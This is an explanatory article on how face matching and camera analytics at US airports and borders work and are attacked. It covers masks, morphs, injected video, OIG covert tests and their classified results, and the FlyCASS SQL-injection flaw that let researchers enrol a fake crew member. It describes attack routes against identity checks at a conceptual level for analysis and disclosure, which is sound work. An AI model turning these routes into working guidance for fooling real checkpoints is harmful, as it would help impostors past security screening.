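# Testing facial recognition and video analytics at transport hubs: spoofed credentials, manipulated video and bug bounties

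## How face checks and camera analytics at transport hubs work and are tested

Airports, border posts and railway stations use two main kinds of software to analyse images of people. Face matching checks a traveller's identity by comparing a live photograph with an earlier one. Video analytics detects people, objects or behaviour in camera footage and alerts staff. An attacker may be able to falsify the inputs to either kind, and government testers, laboratories, independent researchers and bounty hunters have all tried to do so since the mid-2010s.

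Face matching takes two forms. In face verification (1:1), the software compares the live face with one reference image, such as a passport photo. In face identification (1:N), it searches a gallery of enrolled people for the live face. In both forms, the software turns each image into a template, a string of numbers that is similar for two photographs of the same person. It then computes a similarity score for each pair of templates it compares, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score counts as a match.

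Such checks are now routine in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security checkpoints, has CAT-2 identity-checking units at about 350 airports, according to an undated figure in *TSA's face scan is two programs* (van der Velde, 2026). In April 2025, a federal privacy watchdog counted more than 2,100 units with face matching switched on, at more than 250 airports. McConvey (2026) reported in *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11* that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) matches faces on entry at every US airport with international arrivals and on exit at 66 airports, and has checked a billion travellers.

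### From the phone to the boarding gate

A traveller's first check can happen at home. TSA offers members of PreCheck, its scheme for vetted passengers, a lane called Touchless ID in which a camera replaces the document. To join, a member needs a "known traveler number" and a valid passport in an airline profile (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In June 2026, TSA added a way to opt in through Google Wallet (TSA, 2026). CBP has a phone app that scans the text of a travel document and lets eligible foreign visitors report their own departure, according to the *Privacy Impact Assessment for CBP Link* (2025) from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of both agencies. Other remote schemes ask for a picture of an identity document and a selfie, and compare the two faces 1:1. The US government's identity rally tested systems of this kind.

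A remote check has to trust what the phone sends, meaning that it accepts the input without checking it independently, because no officer is there with the user. In a selfie check, that input is the camera stream. The Touchless ID gallery is less exposed to this weakness because TSA fills it with passport and visa photographs that the government already holds.

With the first generation of Credential Authentication Technology (CAT), the machine scanned the document, looked for signs of forgery and confirmed that the traveller had a ticket, while the checkpoint officer compared the face with the photo by eye (TSA, 2024). The newer CAT-2 machines, which Seattle's airport has received, add a camera for this comparison.

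1. The traveller inserts a driving licence or passport, which also turns the camera on.
2. The unit checks whether the document looks genuine and retrieves the traveller's flight and vetting status.
3. The camera photographs the traveller, and software compares that picture 1:1 with the portrait on the document.
4. The officer acts on the results, sending the traveller to PreCheck, standard or enhanced screening, or looking into a problem.

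Travellers may decline to be photographed. According to van der Velde, the officer then turns off the camera and compares the traveller's face with the document by eye, though the unit still reads the document. TSA does not photograph travellers under 18. According to its *Facial Recognition Technology*, it does not keep photographs after a positive match, except in limited testing.

The weak point is the reference photo. A US driving licence has no chip holding a digitally signed portrait, so CAT-2 must use the printed picture. If a forger prints their own face on a false licence, the face comparison will correctly find a match, and only the document check and the passenger lookup can catch the fraud. Face matching helps most against someone carrying another person's genuine document. TSA (2024) credited the technology and an alert officer with stopping such a traveller at Tampa, who had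 an identity document and a boarding pass intended for someone else.

With Touchless ID, the traveller shows no document. The software compares a template of the live photo with what TSA calls a "pre-staged gallery" of templates from passport and visa photos. This is 1:N matching, and a forged licence does not help an impostor get through it. The system depends instead on the passenger data that determine who is in the gallery and on the government file that supplies each photo. The lane is at 65 airports, but The Points Guy (2026) warned that it is not in every terminal and is sometimes out of service, so travellers should still bring identification. An impostor can also use the ordinary lane, so the checkpoint as a whole is no more secure than its document check.

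Two other arrangements change what the officer does. Three airports now have self-service gates for PreCheck and Touchless ID passengers, according to ABC News' *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time* (2026). Airline crew can use a separate lane, where the officer relies on an employment record that comes from the airline. If that record is false, the officer may admit someone who isn't entitled to use the lane, even if the person's face matches.

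The passport e-gates at many borders in Europe and elsewhere, which are different from TSA's self-service gates, compare a live face 1:1 with a portrait stored in the passport's chip. The traveller lays the passport on a reader, which scans the two lines of machine-readable text at the foot of the photo page and uses them to unlock the chip. The gate copies the portrait from the chip and checks the issuing country's digital signature on the data. Many passports also hold a secret key that lets the gate tell an original chip from a copy. While the gate looks the traveller up in border databases, a camera takes a live photo and the software compares it with the chip portrait. The barrier opens if every check passes. Otherwise, an officer takes over, usually from a desk where they supervise several gates.

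The signature makes the chip much harder to falsify than a printed licence. It shows that the issuing country put this portrait in the passport and that nobody has altered it since, but the applicant could still have submitted a portrait that was not a true likeness of one person.

US border officers instead mostly compare travellers' faces with galleries of stored photographs. DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), a rule in force since 26 December 2025, lets the government require any foreign national to be photographed on entering or leaving the country, but US citizens may decline. Before a flight, CBP uses advance passenger data to identify who will be aboard and gathers their photographs from passport, visa and immigration applications and from earlier border inspections. A live photo that matches one of these verifies the traveller's identity,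 though CBP sometimes also takes fingerprints.

The method fails for travellers whose photo is missing from the gallery. In 2024 that was 3% of relevant travellers, excluding countries whose photos CBP does not retain, according to the federal IT Dashboard's *Investment Details*. Those travellers need some other check. Capture conditions are also getting looser. Philadelphia's airport was the first to use new face comparison equipment for arriving members of Global Entry, the border scheme for vetted travellers, according to *Philadelphia International Airport first to deploy U.S. CBP’s new Global Entry arrival* (Falconer, 2026). CBP also wants cameras at 38 terminals that can capture members as they walk, according to *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (Kimery, 2026). Present portals make them stop and line up. A moving face gives the software a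 less controlled picture and probably gives an officer less time to notice a mask.

American airports generally have no separate exit area where officers could inspect departing passengers, so CBP relies on airlines for most of its exit checks. In a voluntary trial that began in February 2023, airline staff photograph travellers at the gate or another identity check and send the pictures to CBP, which compares them with a gallery for the people on the passenger list. Matching at air exit took an average of 0.34 seconds in 2024. CBP (2025) told carriers that they need not verify identity any further if the face matches and the passenger data are correct, so gate staff do not have to open a matched passenger's passport.

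### From the camera to the alert

Video analytics detects people, objects and events without a reference photo, and usually without searching for a particular person. A camera compresses its pictures into a video stream and sends them over a network to a video server, which records the stream and passes it on to control-room screens and the analytics software. Some cameras run the analytics themselves. The software examines individual frames, marks shapes it classifies as people or objects, and gives each detection a confidence score. It then tracks the marked shapes from frame to frame and checks them against a rule, such as whether a person has crossed a line or a bag has stood alone for longer than a set time. If the rule's condition is met, an alert appears on an operator's screen, and the operator looks at the footage and decides whether to send anybody.

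The server processes incoming video as if it were live footage from the right camera, and the analytics software does the same with the video it receives from the server. An operator could notice something wrong with the picture, but in a station with hundreds of cameras, nobody watches most of the feeds until an alert appears.

### Where the attacks enter

The earliest attack in the process uses a false credential record. Without tampering with the camera, the attacker adds or changes an entry in a database that officers rely on, such as a list of airline crew. Even a flawless face matcher does not help if the person at the desk matches the fraudulent entry.

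A morphing attack also starts before the journey, with the passport application. A morph is a single photo blended from two or more faces so that each person can match it. If the passport office accepts one, the chip will carry it with a valid signature, and the passport will pass the gate's document checks.

In a presentation attack, somebody presents a print, a screen or a mask to the camera. The usual defence is presentation attack detection (PAD), also called liveness detection, which looks for signs such as the texture of paper, the glow of a display or the flatness of a photograph. A supervising officer is a second defence, and works well against somebody holding a tablet in front of their face.

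In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds images or video into the system's data path, typically on a phone or computer that the attacker already controls. A detector designed to spot paper and screens may miss the attack, because the injected file can be a clean picture of a face. Injection is mainly a problem for remote checks, because at an airport desk the attacker would first have to get into the agency's own equipment.

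Someone who gains control of a surveillance camera or its server can freeze or replace the video, misleading both the analytics and the operator. The recording that investigators consult later may also be false.

An adversarial example is any input that somebody has altered by optimisation to make a model give a wrong answer. The alteration may be in a passport photo, a digital file or an object carried past a camera, so these attacks are harder to assign to one point in the system. An adversarial pattern worn on the face is also a presentation attack, so the classes overlap. A morph or a mask is meant to resemble a person, whereas an adversarial pattern exploits the particular way a model computes its answer and may look like noise to a human observer or be invisible.

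### Counting errors

Two fractions describe ordinary matching mistakes, and two more describe mistakes in detecting attacks.

- False match rate = comparisons between different people that the system accepts ÷ all comparisons between different people.
- False non-match rate = comparisons of a person with their own photo that the system rejects ÷ all comparisons of people with their own photos.
- APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) = attacks that PAD classes as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type.
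- BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) = genuine presentations that PAD classes as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations.

In each pair, a stricter threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. If an airport with 100,000 passengers a day has a false non-match rate of 1%, staff must manually check 1,000 honest people daily, and operators feel strong pressure to loosen the threshold.

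A false match rate applies to one comparison, so it understates the risk of a false match when software searches a whole gallery. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, a stranger compared with a gallery of 300 people on one flight has roughly a 0.3% chance of matching somebody. With 20,000 people in the gallery, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000, or about 18%, if the comparisons are independent. CBP's practice of building a gallery for each flight therefore improves security as well as saving time.

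Standard false match rates also assume that the impostor makes no effort to look like the victim. Testers usually compute them by comparing photographs of different people, without masks or morphs, so even an excellent rate doesn't show how well the system resists either. APCER measures how often PAD misses an attack, but not whether the fake face then matches the victim. If PAD misses 10% of masks of a certain kind, and half of those match, 5% of attempts succeed.

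The international standard for testing PAD is ISO/IEC 30107-3. It has testers report APCER separately for each type, or "species", of attack, meaning fakes made in the same general way, such as paper prints or silicone masks. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 prints, none of which succeeds, and 10 masks, five of which succeed. The pooled success rate is 4.5%, but the rates by type are 0% for prints and 50% for masks. The pooled figure hides a weakness that an attacker could exploit by using a mask. The standard specifies how to test and report but sets no pass mark, so a product can conform to it and still be easy to fool. It does not cover injection attacks.

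Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt. Suppose the true success rate of some attack is p and testers make n independent attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate still compatible with no successes at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^150 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.0198.

If all 150 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, dividing 3 by the number of attempts. To lower the limit to 0.1%, testers would need 3,000 failed attacks in a row.

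The calculation also overstates how much most real tests show. If the 150 attempts comprise 25 each of six types of attack, the limit for any one type is about 11%. Attempts with the same mask on the same camera are also not independent, so they provide less information than attempts with 150 different masks. How much a 2% rate matters depends on what happens after a failed attempt. At a checkpoint, the attacker may be arrested after the first failure. Against a remote check that allowed unlimited retries, an attacker with a 2% chance each time would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 tries.

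### Who may test what

Where a result comes from matters as much as the rate, because permission decides which parts of the system the testers can reach.

| Kind of test | Who authorises it | What the testers may touch |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory benchmark | The laboratory and the developer who submits software | Stored images and the submitted software |
| Scenario test | The agency or company that commissions it | Real devices in a mock-up, with volunteers and prepared attacks |
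| Covert test | The agency that runs the checkpoint, or a body with legal power to inspect it | A working checkpoint whose staff do not know about the test, within agreed limits |
| Uninvited research | Nobody at the operator | Lawfully, little beyond the researchers' own equipment and documents and public material |
| Bug bounty | The owner of the system, through published rules | Only the systems and methods within the stated scope |

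Benchmarks use the largest samples but are the least realistic tests. TSA says it uses algorithms from vendors ranked at the top of the continuing evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory. Such a ranking is good evidence about the matching software, but it does not cover the lighting at a particular desk, a forged licence that supplies the reference photo, or a tired officer. A scenario test uses cameras and live people, but everyone involved knows that attacks are coming, and the organisers choose which ones.

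Only a covert test measures the machine and the officer together under normal conditions. Its drawbacks are small samples and secrecy. When DHS's Inspector General audited CAT-2, the public got an unclassified summary, but the security details stayed classified. Uninvited researchers can publish what they like within the law and have no vendor to please. But they often cannot confirm how the live system is set up, and anyone who tries a false identity at a real border risks prosecution, whatever the motive.

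A bug bounty reduces that legal risk by paying outside researchers for valid reports of flaws within a stated scope. A vulnerability disclosure policy also gives researchers rules for reporting flaws, usually without payment. Both suit websites and software, which many people can test at once without delaying passengers. Their rules commonly forbid physical intrusion and deceiving staff, which excludes wearing a mask to test a working checkpoint.

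## Covert tests of face matching at US airport checkpoints

Government auditors can try to fool the staff of a working checkpoint, which bug bounty hunters are not allowed to do. At US airports, one such auditor is the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog that audits TSA and the department's other agencies. Its testers tried to get simulated weapons and explosives past screeners long before TSA had face matching. They tested the identity check in OIG-26-27, an audit released on 15 September 2026.

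OIG opened the audit in February 2025, after a letter from a bipartisan group of senators. *US Inspector General to audit TSA's use of facial recognition technology* (Bielby, 2025) reported that the audit aimed to determine how far TSA's technology helps officers identify persons of interest (people the authorities want to find or screen more closely) and authenticate travellers' information while protecting privacy. CAT-2 matches the traveller to a document and uses the identity on the document to retrieve the vetting result. It does not search for persons of interest by face, so a wanted person who passes under somebody else's name also escapes vetting.

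The fullest public account of the results is *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), published by Bureaucracy Times, a website openly hostile to the programme. It reports that the covert tests led to three findings and six recommendations. TSA accepted five and rejected one, and two of the six remain open and unresolved. These counts come from Bureaucracy Times alone. OIG did not publish how often officers caught or missed a false ID, and wrote only that further details were "classified or otherwise not available for public release". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes TSA's face matching, also describes the detailed findings as classified.

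The six recommendations are some evidence that the testers found faults, since auditors seldom ask for changes to a system that works as intended, but they do not show how often a false identity got through. The recommendation TSA rejected is also hard to interpret, because it could have been anything from an expensive change to the machines to a minor change in procedure. Bureaucracy Times takes OIG's overall message to be that the programme is "basically fine". That could be true even if the programme has serious faults, since a machine may catch more impostors than an unaided officer and still miss many.

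Even a published success rate would need careful reading, because the machine and the officer fail in different ways. Let m be the chance that CAT-2 raises no alarm at a false identity, c the chance that the officer then catches it unaided, and w the chance that the officer waves the traveller through despite an alarm. The impostor's chance of success is

m(1 − c) + (1 − m)w.

Suppose, for illustration, that m is 5%, c is 20% and w is 10%. The impostor then succeeds 13.5% of the time, mostly because officers override correct alarms. Halving m with better software would reduce that rate only to about 11.8%, while halving w with better training would reduce it to about 8.8%. An auditor who saw only the overall success rate could not tell TSA which improvement to fund.

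The results also depend on the mix of attempts, since a borrowed licence and a forged one test different parts of the system, and on the choice of lane, since some lanes may still have the older machine without a camera. Testers who used only CAT-2 lanes and always agreed to the photograph would measure the technology at its best, but an impostor has no reason to do either.

### What the published accuracy figures measure

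DHS has published figures for how well the software recognises honest people. Its January 2025 review found the technology more than 99% accurate, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). Volunteers who identified as Black had the lowest matching success rate of any demographic group, at 98%.

That 98% is the share of volunteers whom the software correctly matched to their own identity documents, so the corresponding false non-match rate is 2%, compared with less than 1% for volunteers as a whole. The difference matters to the people who are stopped, but neither rate measures how often the software accepts impostors, since software that accepted every face as a match would score 100%.

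To assess security with volunteers, DHS would also need to report how often the software accepts a person who presents a lookalike's document, and how often it accepts masks or other fakes.

Other federal reviewers have asked for more evidence from the field. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2024 that accuracy had improved in laboratories but that hardly anyone had rigorously studied how these systems perform in use across demographic groups. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal privacy watchdog, finished a six-year review of TSA's programme in May 2025. They found that DHS's Chief Privacy Officer had never carried out the compliance review that department policy requires, and that TSA had not scheduled one.

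The board's staff recommended independent public audits, a proper privacy assessment, and a requirement that vendors complete accuracy tests across demographic groups before deployment. OIG-26-27 only partly meets the first recommendation. OIG is independent of TSA and tested working checkpoints, but the public summary omits the results outsiders would need to judge the technology's security value.

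### Who could reach the passenger data

OIG disclosed more about privacy. According to Bureaucracy Times, the auditors found nothing wrong with TSA's routine deletion of passenger data. However, CAT-2's vendor could open and copy sensitive passenger information, including images of driving licences and passports, while fixing faults or upgrading software. TSA did not know when this was happening. It had no policy on such access, no log of data leaving the system and no way to confirm that the vendor had deleted its copies, and nobody told the passengers whose documents the vendor had copied.

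The finding about vendor access is better supported than the counts of recommendations. Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* that the vendor could extract passport and licence images without the agency's knowledge. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope and Ladun (2026) quoted OIG's judgement in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* that the technology had a "significant weakness" in how it protects passenger data. TSA accepted all three of OIG's recommendations about the vendor, though one is still open. It is unclear from Bureaucracy Times whether those three are among the six recommendations it counts for the audit's covert tests.

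Without a log, TSA cannot determine whether the vendor misused any image. TSA's assurance that it deletes photographs after a match covers only its own handling of the live picture. An image of the same traveller's passport could remain on a vendor's computer even if TSA deleted its photographs on schedule.

A leak of identity document images from checkpoint machines could also contribute indirectly to spoofing, by helping somebody impersonate a passenger elsewhere, even if nobody ever fooled the checkpoint. These images contain a portrait and personal details, and remote identity checks ask for much the same material.

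About two weeks after OIG-26-27, OIG published an audit of TSA's access controls, the rules and settings that decide who can log in to which system. This was not a covert test. As Wilkinson (2026), in *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds*, reported, the auditors examined TSA's protocols, documentation and management of accounts. They found three failings:

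- TSA had not secured its privileged accounts, which carry wider powers than an ordinary user's.
- It had not carried out annual reviews of who had access.
- It did not consistently disable the accounts of employees who had left.

The auditors blamed the weaknesses on shortages of staff, resources and time, and on inadequate policies. They warned that an attacker could exploit them to compromise TSA's network, reach sensitive information and cause "serious or catastrophic damage to operations and assets". TSA has about 60,000 employees, so even a small share of neglected accounts would give an intruder many to try. Since the audit, the agency has evaluated the permissions on its privileged accounts and begun monthly reviews of access controls. It is also developing a formal process for removing people's access sooner when they leave. OIG had audited access controls at DHS agencies four times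 before, and in September 2026 it reported similar neglect at CBP.

*DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion* (Kimery, 2026) discusses these failures alongside TSA's growing use of biometrics. The connection is reasonable, but Wilkinson does not report that the auditors broke into CAT-2 or altered a passenger's record. The audit does establish a weakness in the controls on which a face check partly depends. An intruder who can change the records a checkpoint relies on does not need to deceive its camera, as outside researchers demonstrated with the records for the airline crew lane.

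### Earlier tests for weapons and explosives

In OIG's better-known covert tests, testers tried to carry simulated weapons or explosives past the screeners. The results depended on scanners, search procedures and officers' attention, so their failure rates don't apply to face matching. The tests are still useful here as a record of what OIG usually makes public and how TSA has responded.

In 2015, the testers concentrated on body scanners. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* reported that OIG found "extremely high failure rates". ABC News reported in June 2015 that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, or more than 95%. In Senate testimony, Roth (2016), then Inspector General, contrasted TSA's strong response with its responses to earlier covert tests. DHS and TSA had begun making changes well before the audit was final, and a special team drew up 22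 major corrective actions. When Roth testified, 21 of the 22 recommendations were still open, but he was satisfied with the response.

Two years after the 2015 tests, OIG again found weaknesses in checkpoint equipment and in how officers did their jobs. It classified the report and made eight recommendations, and TSA agreed with the findings. A source quoted by ABC News put the failure rate at around 80%, according to International Airport Review.

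The 80% figure comes from a leak that gave no sample size. If testers had succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 56% to 94%. Either end of that range would be alarming at a checkpoint. But if testers then succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts (60%) in a later test, that would not establish that screening had improved, because the difference could be due to chance.

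Even less is public about other tests. After covert tests of checked-baggage screening, OIG released a summary that identified vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, procedures and equipment, according to HSToday. The test results were either classified or Sensitive Security Information, a category that restricts details useful to an attacker without classifying them. OIG made three recommendations and TSA accepted them all, but the public never learned what they were. Public information about the covert half of OIG-26-27 is similarly limited.

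DHS went much further in restricting access to a checkpoint audit that OIG completed on 1 November 2025. Red-team testers had again tried to get simulated weapons or explosives through, and the investigators questioned whether the technology could find threats in footwear well enough to support a new policy of letting passengers keep their shoes on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, based on internal correspondence that its reporters reviewed in March 2026, said that DHS had a key finding raised to Top Secret and allowed only 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, to see it: three members of Congress, two OIG employees, seven DHS employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President.

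TSA, which had to fix the weakness, therefore could not read the finding. By law and department policy, agencies have 90 days to state whether they agree with an audit and what they will do about it, which gave TSA until 30 January 2026. On 4 March, the Inspector General, Joseph Cuffari, wrote that he had received no written or oral response from DHS or TSA. Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, had told lawmakers under oath that all the recommendations had been carried out. Cuffari had asked her to lift the restriction, but she had not. CBS News did not report a failure rate.

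### Whether to publish the results

The usual defence of secrecy is that a detailed account of a successful test would help readers repeat it. Even Bureaucracy Times, which objects to the classification of OIG-26-27, accepts that an agency has grounds for withholding a guide to beating its checkpoints. Some statistics on identity checks raise the same worry. If OIG reported that officers caught nearly every borrowed passport but missed half of the forged licences, that alone would be enough for a reader to choose a forged licence. The danger lasts until the weakness is fixed, and replacing machines or retraining officers across hundreds of airports takes time.

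Secrecy also protects the tests themselves, which stop working once staff know whom to expect. A March 2009 OIG report, covered by Defense Daily, described a message sent over TSA's internal network that warned of covert testers. The message said they were travelling as a couple with boarding passes they had altered, and that the woman, who was white, was using an identity document with a picture of an Asian woman. The head of the office responsible had not approved the message and tried to recall it within 14 minutes, but he never told the Inspector General that the tests had been compromised.

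The episode is a good reason to hide testers' methods and identities, but a much weaker reason to hide totals. A guard who learns that testers succeeded in a fifth of last year's attempts still doesn't know whom to look for this year, and an impostor who reads the same figure doesn't know which attempts worked. The best objection to publishing only a total is that a high one might embolden people who would otherwise not try. This is hard to rule out, but impostors also have to consider the chance of arrest. Even at an 80% success rate, one attempt in five would end in an encounter with the police.

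One argument for publishing the rates is that travellers and legislators need them to make decisions. TSA asks travellers to accept being photographed for security, and it continues to add machines. Without any measure of how many false identities the machines stop, neither travellers nor most legislators can weigh that benefit against the risk to passengers' data, which OIG did describe in public. A Senate bill with supporters in both parties, the Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025, would require an alternative to face matching at every checkpoint and limit how long TSA may keep the data, but it has not left committee. Members of Congress can sometimes get a classified briefing, as a House committee did in 2017, but they may not discuss it in public.

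Publicity might also speed up repairs. TSA responded vigorously after the 2015 tests, whose poor results became widely known, but did not respond for months after the 2025 audit, whose key finding only 13 people could see. Two cases cannot prove this, particularly since different administrations were in charge and the second audit coincided with a long lapse in DHS funding. The 2025 case does show that classification, which is meant to hide a weakness from attackers until it is fixed, can defeat its purpose by also hiding the weakness from the people who would fix it.

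OIG could publish the success rates of its covert tests without describing its methods. It could report how many attempts were made and how many succeeded, separate identity tests from weapons tests, and wait until TSA had addressed the worst weaknesses. It would also need to say whether the face-matching camera was in use, because a total that mixed CAT-2 lanes with older ones would reveal little about the software. Each extra category would help an attacker slightly and, with small samples, make each rate less certain. A single rate for attempts at CAT-2 units, published with its sample size, would avoid most of these drawbacks and still be far more than OIG has released.

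## A false crew record: the FlyCASS flaw

For years, pilots and flight attendants at most US airports could reach the departure gates without going through a scanner. They used a separate lane under Known Crewmember (KCM), a joint scheme with the pilots' union that the trade group Airlines for America managed from 2011. A TSA officer at the lane confirmed that each person worked for an airline, and crew could use it even for personal domestic trips. In April 2024, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found that they could add anyone to the list of people entitled to use the lane.

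### How an officer confirmed a crew member

Airlines keep their staff records in different systems, so an officer's query had to travel to the right one. Carroll and Curry (2024), in *Bypassing airport security via SQL injection*, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The crew member showed identity documents and either presented a KCM barcode or gave the officer an employee number and the name of the airline.
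2. The officer's laptop sent a request to a central hub run by ARINC, a subsidiary of Collins Aerospace.
3. The hub passed the request to that airline's own system.
4. The airline's system returned the person's employment status and a photo.
5. The officer compared the photo with the person and, if everything agreed, let them through.

A sister system, the Cockpit Access Security System (CASS), controls who may ride in the jumpseat, a spare seat behind the flying pilots that other pilots use for commuting. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, pilots lost the right to ride in other airlines' cockpits. They regained it through changes to CASS that let gate agents quickly verify a pilot's employment, according to *Reestablishing Jumpseating as a Safety, Security Priority*, by the pilots' union ALPA. ARINC (2011) reported that most domestic airlines used its version of the system. The gate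 agent sends a query much like the officer's and tells the crew if the result is positive.

Both systems depend on the employment check. Airline crew aren't searched because they have passed a background check, and someone who doesn't work for an airline may never have had one.

Seventy-seven airlines took part in KCM, and an entry from any of them could open the lane, so the whole programme was only as secure as the least secure airline system. If, for illustration, each airline had a separate system with a 2% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw would be 1 − 0.98^77, or about 79%. In reality, some small airlines shared a supplier, which gave an attacker fewer systems to try but meant that one flaw would expose several airlines.

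### What Carroll and Curry did

The supplier was FlyCASS, a website apparently run by one person, which let small airlines answer KCM and CASS queries without building their own software. Each airline had its own login page. Carroll and Curry found that the site inserted whatever a visitor typed as a username directly into a database query, so the database would run suitably chosen text as a command. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the oldest and best understood in web software, and standard programming methods prevent it.

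The flaw gave the researchers administrator rights at Air Transport International, a cargo airline, which let them edit its list of pilots and flight attendants. FlyCASS required no further approval to add a name. They created an employee called "Test TestOnly", attached a photo of their choice and authorised the record for KCM and CASS. When they looked up the new employee with the site's query function, it showed the record as approved for both programmes. They began reporting the flaw as soon as they found it, and also found several other serious problems.

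MITRE's *CVE-2024-8395* (2024), the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10 because an outsider could attack over the internet without an account. That score measures damage to FlyCASS itself. The entry also gives a score of 9.3 under a newer version of the scoring system, which rates effects on other systems separately, and it lists those effects as "none". The database's only purpose was to tell officers and gate agents whom to admit, so these ratings leave out most of the danger.

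### Why a better face matcher would not have helped

The officer at a KCM lane compared faces by eye, but even excellent face-matching software would not have detected that the person in the reference picture should not be on the list.

Suppose the software had a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and a false non-match rate of 1%. An impostor who claims to be a real pilot has about a 0.001% chance of being accepted when the software compares their face with that pilot's photo. If the impostor has first put their own photo in the record, the software compares two images of the same person, and the chance rises to 99%. Cutting the false non-match rate to 0.1% would raise it to 99.9%, so improving the matcher would slightly help the attacker. Liveness detection would not stop the attack either, since the face in front of the camera is real.

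The defences that work against a corrupted record apply before the face check. FlyCASS could have required a second person to approve each new employee, or the hub could have checked new names against a separate list of vetted crew. The photo could also have come from a source that the airline's administrator could not edit. A digital signature like the one on a passport chip would have exposed an outsider's changes to stored records. But if FlyCASS had automatically signed whatever an administrator entered, the false employee would also have had a valid signature.

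### The disclosure and the dispute

Carroll and Curry first approached the organisations that relied on FlyCASS because they did not want to alarm its operator.

- **23 April 2024:** They reported the flaw to ARINC and the Federal Aviation Administration. Their narrative has them telling DHS on the same day, but their dated list puts that on 24 April, through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA.
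- **25 April:** DHS's chief information security officer confirmed that the department was working on the problem.
- **7 May:** The same official confirmed that FlyCASS no longer had a connection to KCM or CASS.
- **17 May and 4 June:** The researchers wrote to the official about statements TSA had made, and received no reply.
- **29 August:** They published their account.
- **5 September:** The catalogue entry appeared, crediting both men.

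The reporting process worked well while the flaw was being repaired. DHS replied within two days and cut the connection within two weeks, and FlyCASS later appears to have fixed its site. But communication broke down when the researchers tried to agree with officials on what to tell the public.

Carroll and Curry report that TSA's press office said nobody could have used the flaw to get into a KCM lane, because TSA vets new members before issuing them a barcode. The researchers replied that a person didn't need a barcode, because an officer could enter an employee number by hand. They say TSA then deleted the passage on its website that mentioned manual entry and did not respond to their correction, while the officers' software still accepted typed numbers.

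The researchers also pointed out that an attacker with the same administrator rights could have changed the name and photo of someone already enrolled instead of adding a new member, which would probably have avoided any vetting of newcomers. Someone who obtained an unassigned barcode card could have linked it to an employee number on the KCM website. TSA's argument about vetting does not cover either method.

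In a later statement, reported in SecurityWeek's *CISA Breaks Silence on Controversial ‘Airport Security Bypass’ Vulnerability*, TSA accepted that a test had put an unverified name on a list of crew members. It stressed that the database belonged to a third party, that no government system had been compromised, and that TSA did not rely on the database alone. TechSpot added the same statement to its story at TSA's request. These points may all be true, but they do not answer the researchers, because TSA officers acted on the records FlyCASS supplied even though it was outside the government's network. TSA also said the "activities" had no effect on transport security, but that covers only what Carroll and Curry did with the flaw, not what a criminal could have done.

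CISA told SecurityWeek that it had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, and its November 2025 assessment in the catalogue still lists no exploitation. This is only partly reassuring, because a false employee with a plausible name would have been hard to tell from a real one.

### How far an impostor would have got

Carroll and Curry showed that an outsider could create a false record of an authorised crew member, and that a query inside FlyCASS returned an approval for it. Nobody used the record to pass a checkpoint or board an aircraft. Carroll and Curry also did not run the query from an officer's laptop, though they had good reason to expect the same result there, since FlyCASS was meant to supply those results.

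An impostor would also have had to get past the officer. According to TSA's *Known Crewmember*, a page of programme rules as they stood in 2025, crew in uniform had to show a government photo ID and an airline ID, and crew out of uniform needed a third document. TSA also picked some crew at random for ordinary screening. Everyone also had to scan a barcode card. That requirement would support TSA's case if officers always enforced it, but such a rule does not prevent an officer from typing in a number when a card fails to scan.

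The document checks are weaker against this attack than they look. An attacker who enrolled under their own name could have shown a genuine driving licence. Only the airline ID would have been false, and the officer would have examined it while a database on the screen listed its holder as an airline employee. If the attacker sought cockpit access, the gate agent and the flying crew might also have noticed something odd about a visitor claiming to be a pilot.

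Carroll and Curry wrote that anyone with basic knowledge of the technique could have skipped screening and reached the cockpit. Their test showed only that an outsider could defeat the most important check in both systems. Getting through would still have depended on a forged card and an officer failing to notice it. TSA could have tested this by planting a false record and sending a covert tester to the lane, as OIG's testers do with false identities. If it did, it has not published the result.

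### Testing a site without an invitation

Carroll and Curry had no permission from FlyCASS, ARINC or any airline. US federal law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and the statute has no exception for good intentions. Trying a login page is a grey area, but it is much harder to argue that entering an airline's account and adding an employee to a live security database was authorised.

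In May 2022, the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to bring charges over research done in good faith to find and fix flaws, if the researcher takes care to avoid harm. This policy gives people like Carroll and Curry considerable protection in practice, but it did not change the law. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. An official programme such as Hack DHS, in which the owner authorises testing in advance, might not have helped either, because FlyCASS did not belong to DHS.

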